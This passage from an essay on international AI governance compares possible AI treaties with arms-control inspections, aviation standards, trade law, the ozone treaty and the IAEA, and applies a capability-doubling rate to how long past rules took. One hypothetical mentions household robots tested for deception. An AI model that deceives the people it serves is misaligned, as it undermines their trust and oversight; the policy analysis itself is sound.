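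Arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, may be a better precedent. Under the first START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, each side inspected the other's sites, sometimes at short notice. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at certain missile factories, where they could search vehicles large enough to carry a missile. No international agency took part, and a joint commission settled disagreements by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted inspections under a successor treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Rivals can evidently inspect each other's most sensitive sites, but the inspections depend on both sides' continued consent.

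### Aviation, trade law and ozone as models

ICAO's standards work largely because governments can turn foreign aircraft away. In an AI version, a company could sell its models abroad only if its home government regulated them to an international standard. One large market could start this alone, as the United States did when it began rating other countries' aviation authorities. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, thinks binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable for now, which leaves "national frameworks applied globally", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

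But an airliner has to land somewhere, while people can download a model or use a foreign service over the internet. The threat of losing market access would be stronger against companies that sell to banks and hospitals than against developers who give their models away. For this route to work, countries would need AI regulators with enough trained staff, a minimum standard that auditors could check, and laws that tie market access to the audit results. They would also have to be willing to block American or Chinese models that their own businesses rely on.

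The trade-law route would start with standards from the ISO, the IEC and the ITU. WTO rules could then give those standards some legal weight. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for testing foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. A state-backed Chinese academy is leading work on a testing system based on it. Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU considers standards the most practical place to start cooperating. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, says standards also give companies credibility and access to markets.

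Trade law could make such standards matter, but it would not always improve safety. Suppose an international standard tests household robots for accuracy but barely tests for deception, and one country adds a much stricter deception test. An exporting country could challenge the extra test, though it would have to show that the international standard already met the importing country's aims. WTO law would not require a country without safety tests to introduce them.

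For this route to improve safety, engineers would first have to finish standards that cover dangerous capabilities, through bodies open to all countries. Governments would then have to make these standards mandatory by treaty or national law, especially for online services, which the WTO's agreement on technical barriers doesn't cover. The WTO would also need a working appeals system.

Parties to the ozone treaty can keep its limits up to date by voting to tighten them after expert reports, and these votes bind every member. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly want an expert panel to revise compute limits regularly as training methods improve. For example, if better methods let developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the panel might recommend lowering a limit of 10^26 operations to 10^25. The European Commission can already update the thresholds in the AI Act without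 a full vote of the European Parliament.

An AI treaty of this kind would need an initial limit that the leading countries accepted and reliable records of who owns advanced chips. It would also need a fund or trade restrictions to give other countries a reason to join, and experts free to recommend limits, which the UN panel is not allowed to do. Another problem is that an AI company that stopped at a compute limit might have nothing as good to sell instead, whereas companies that stopped making CFCs could sell other chemicals. This route would give governments the most control of the three, and it would probably be the hardest to start.

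### Nuclear agreements and the speed of AI

METR estimated in November 2026 that AI's time horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The table applies this doubling rate to the time that some international rules took.

| Step | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
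|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident to treaty on reporting accidents | 5 months | 1.4 |
| 1990 vote on faster CFC cuts to legal effect | 8 months | 2.3 |
| Adoption of the WHO's 2024 amendments to legal effect for most states | 16 months | 4.3 |
| Proposal of a typical ICAO standard to adoption | 2 years | 6.7 |
| Chernobyl accident to Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | 27 |
| IAEA's founding to model Additional Protocol | 40 years | 133 |

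In five months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^1.4, or about 2.6. If a model could handle 24-hour tasks when an accident happened, its successor could handle tasks of about 63 hours by the time governments adopted the treaty. This growth would matter, but a rule about reporting accidents would still make sense.

The lower rows are arithmetic, not forecasts. After 27 doublings, 24-hour tasks would become tasks that take a person hundreds of thousands of years, which nobody could set or grade. Small errors in the rate compound. The UN panel's slowest estimate was a doubling every seven months, which gives growth of 1.6 times over five months, compared with 2.6 times at METR's rate. Over eight years, it gives about 13,000 times, compared with more than 100 million. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the trend, and AI that does more of its own research could speed it up.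 Progress in software may not carry over to work in a laboratory or a government office.

A treaty that fixes technical thresholds and needs ratification for each change would very likely fall behind the technology. Governments could put lasting duties in the treaty, such as reporting accidents and admitting inspectors, and let a smaller body revise the thresholds. They could also prepare the text in advance, as the IAEA did with its accident-reporting guidelines before Chernobyl. The tools that "Pacing the Frontier" calls for would also take time to develop, which is a good reason to start before governments agree on when to use them.

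### Should the assessors also enforce?

Velasco and colleagues argue for keeping scientific assessment apart from regulation, and their argument has some force for AI. If the same experts judged how dangerous a model was and then penalized its developer, companies would have more reason to hide evidence, and governments more reason to fight over who joined the panel.

But separating science completely from compliance would leave the scientists short of evidence. The UN's AI panel can't demand test results from companies, while inspectors with access to data centers might see the evidence it needs. The ozone treaty is a sensible compromise, with separate groups for science and compliance under the same member governments. An AI treaty could go further by requiring companies to give the scientists confidential access to safety tests and incident reports. Government representatives could then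 decide on penalties, as the IAEA's Board does after inspectors report.

### Starting with all states or a few

A treaty open to all countries from the start would have more legitimacy, and they would be less able to complain that others wrote the rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) favors a system centered on the UN, partly because countries differ so much in their needs and their ability to regulate. But Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a summit in Geneva in July 2026 that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible". The ITU's summit that week launched a commission on AI with more than 40 members, including heads of state and technology executives. The American and Chinese governments were absent, and the commission can't make rules.

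A small group could move faster and still cover most of the problem, as the ozone treaty did with only 60 members in 1990. Gomes cites estimates that the United States and China alone have about 90 percent of AI cluster performance.

Ho and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks are wary of countries on its public warning lists.

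A small club, however, can look like an attempt by rich countries to keep a technology for themselves. Some governments still resist wider inspections because of unequal treatment under the NPT. The IAEA reduces this problem by opening membership to all countries while reserving influence for the leading ones. Thirteen of the 35 seats on its Board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 with regional balance.

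It makes more sense to start limits on the largest training runs with the United States and China than to wait for 193 governments. Other countries would need clear terms for joining, a vote on later rules and some benefit in return, or they might host the data centers that the founders had agreed not to build. A club without the United States or China, such as the Paris group, can develop tests and share incident reports, but it can't verify what happens in the data centers where most of the world's AI computing takes place.
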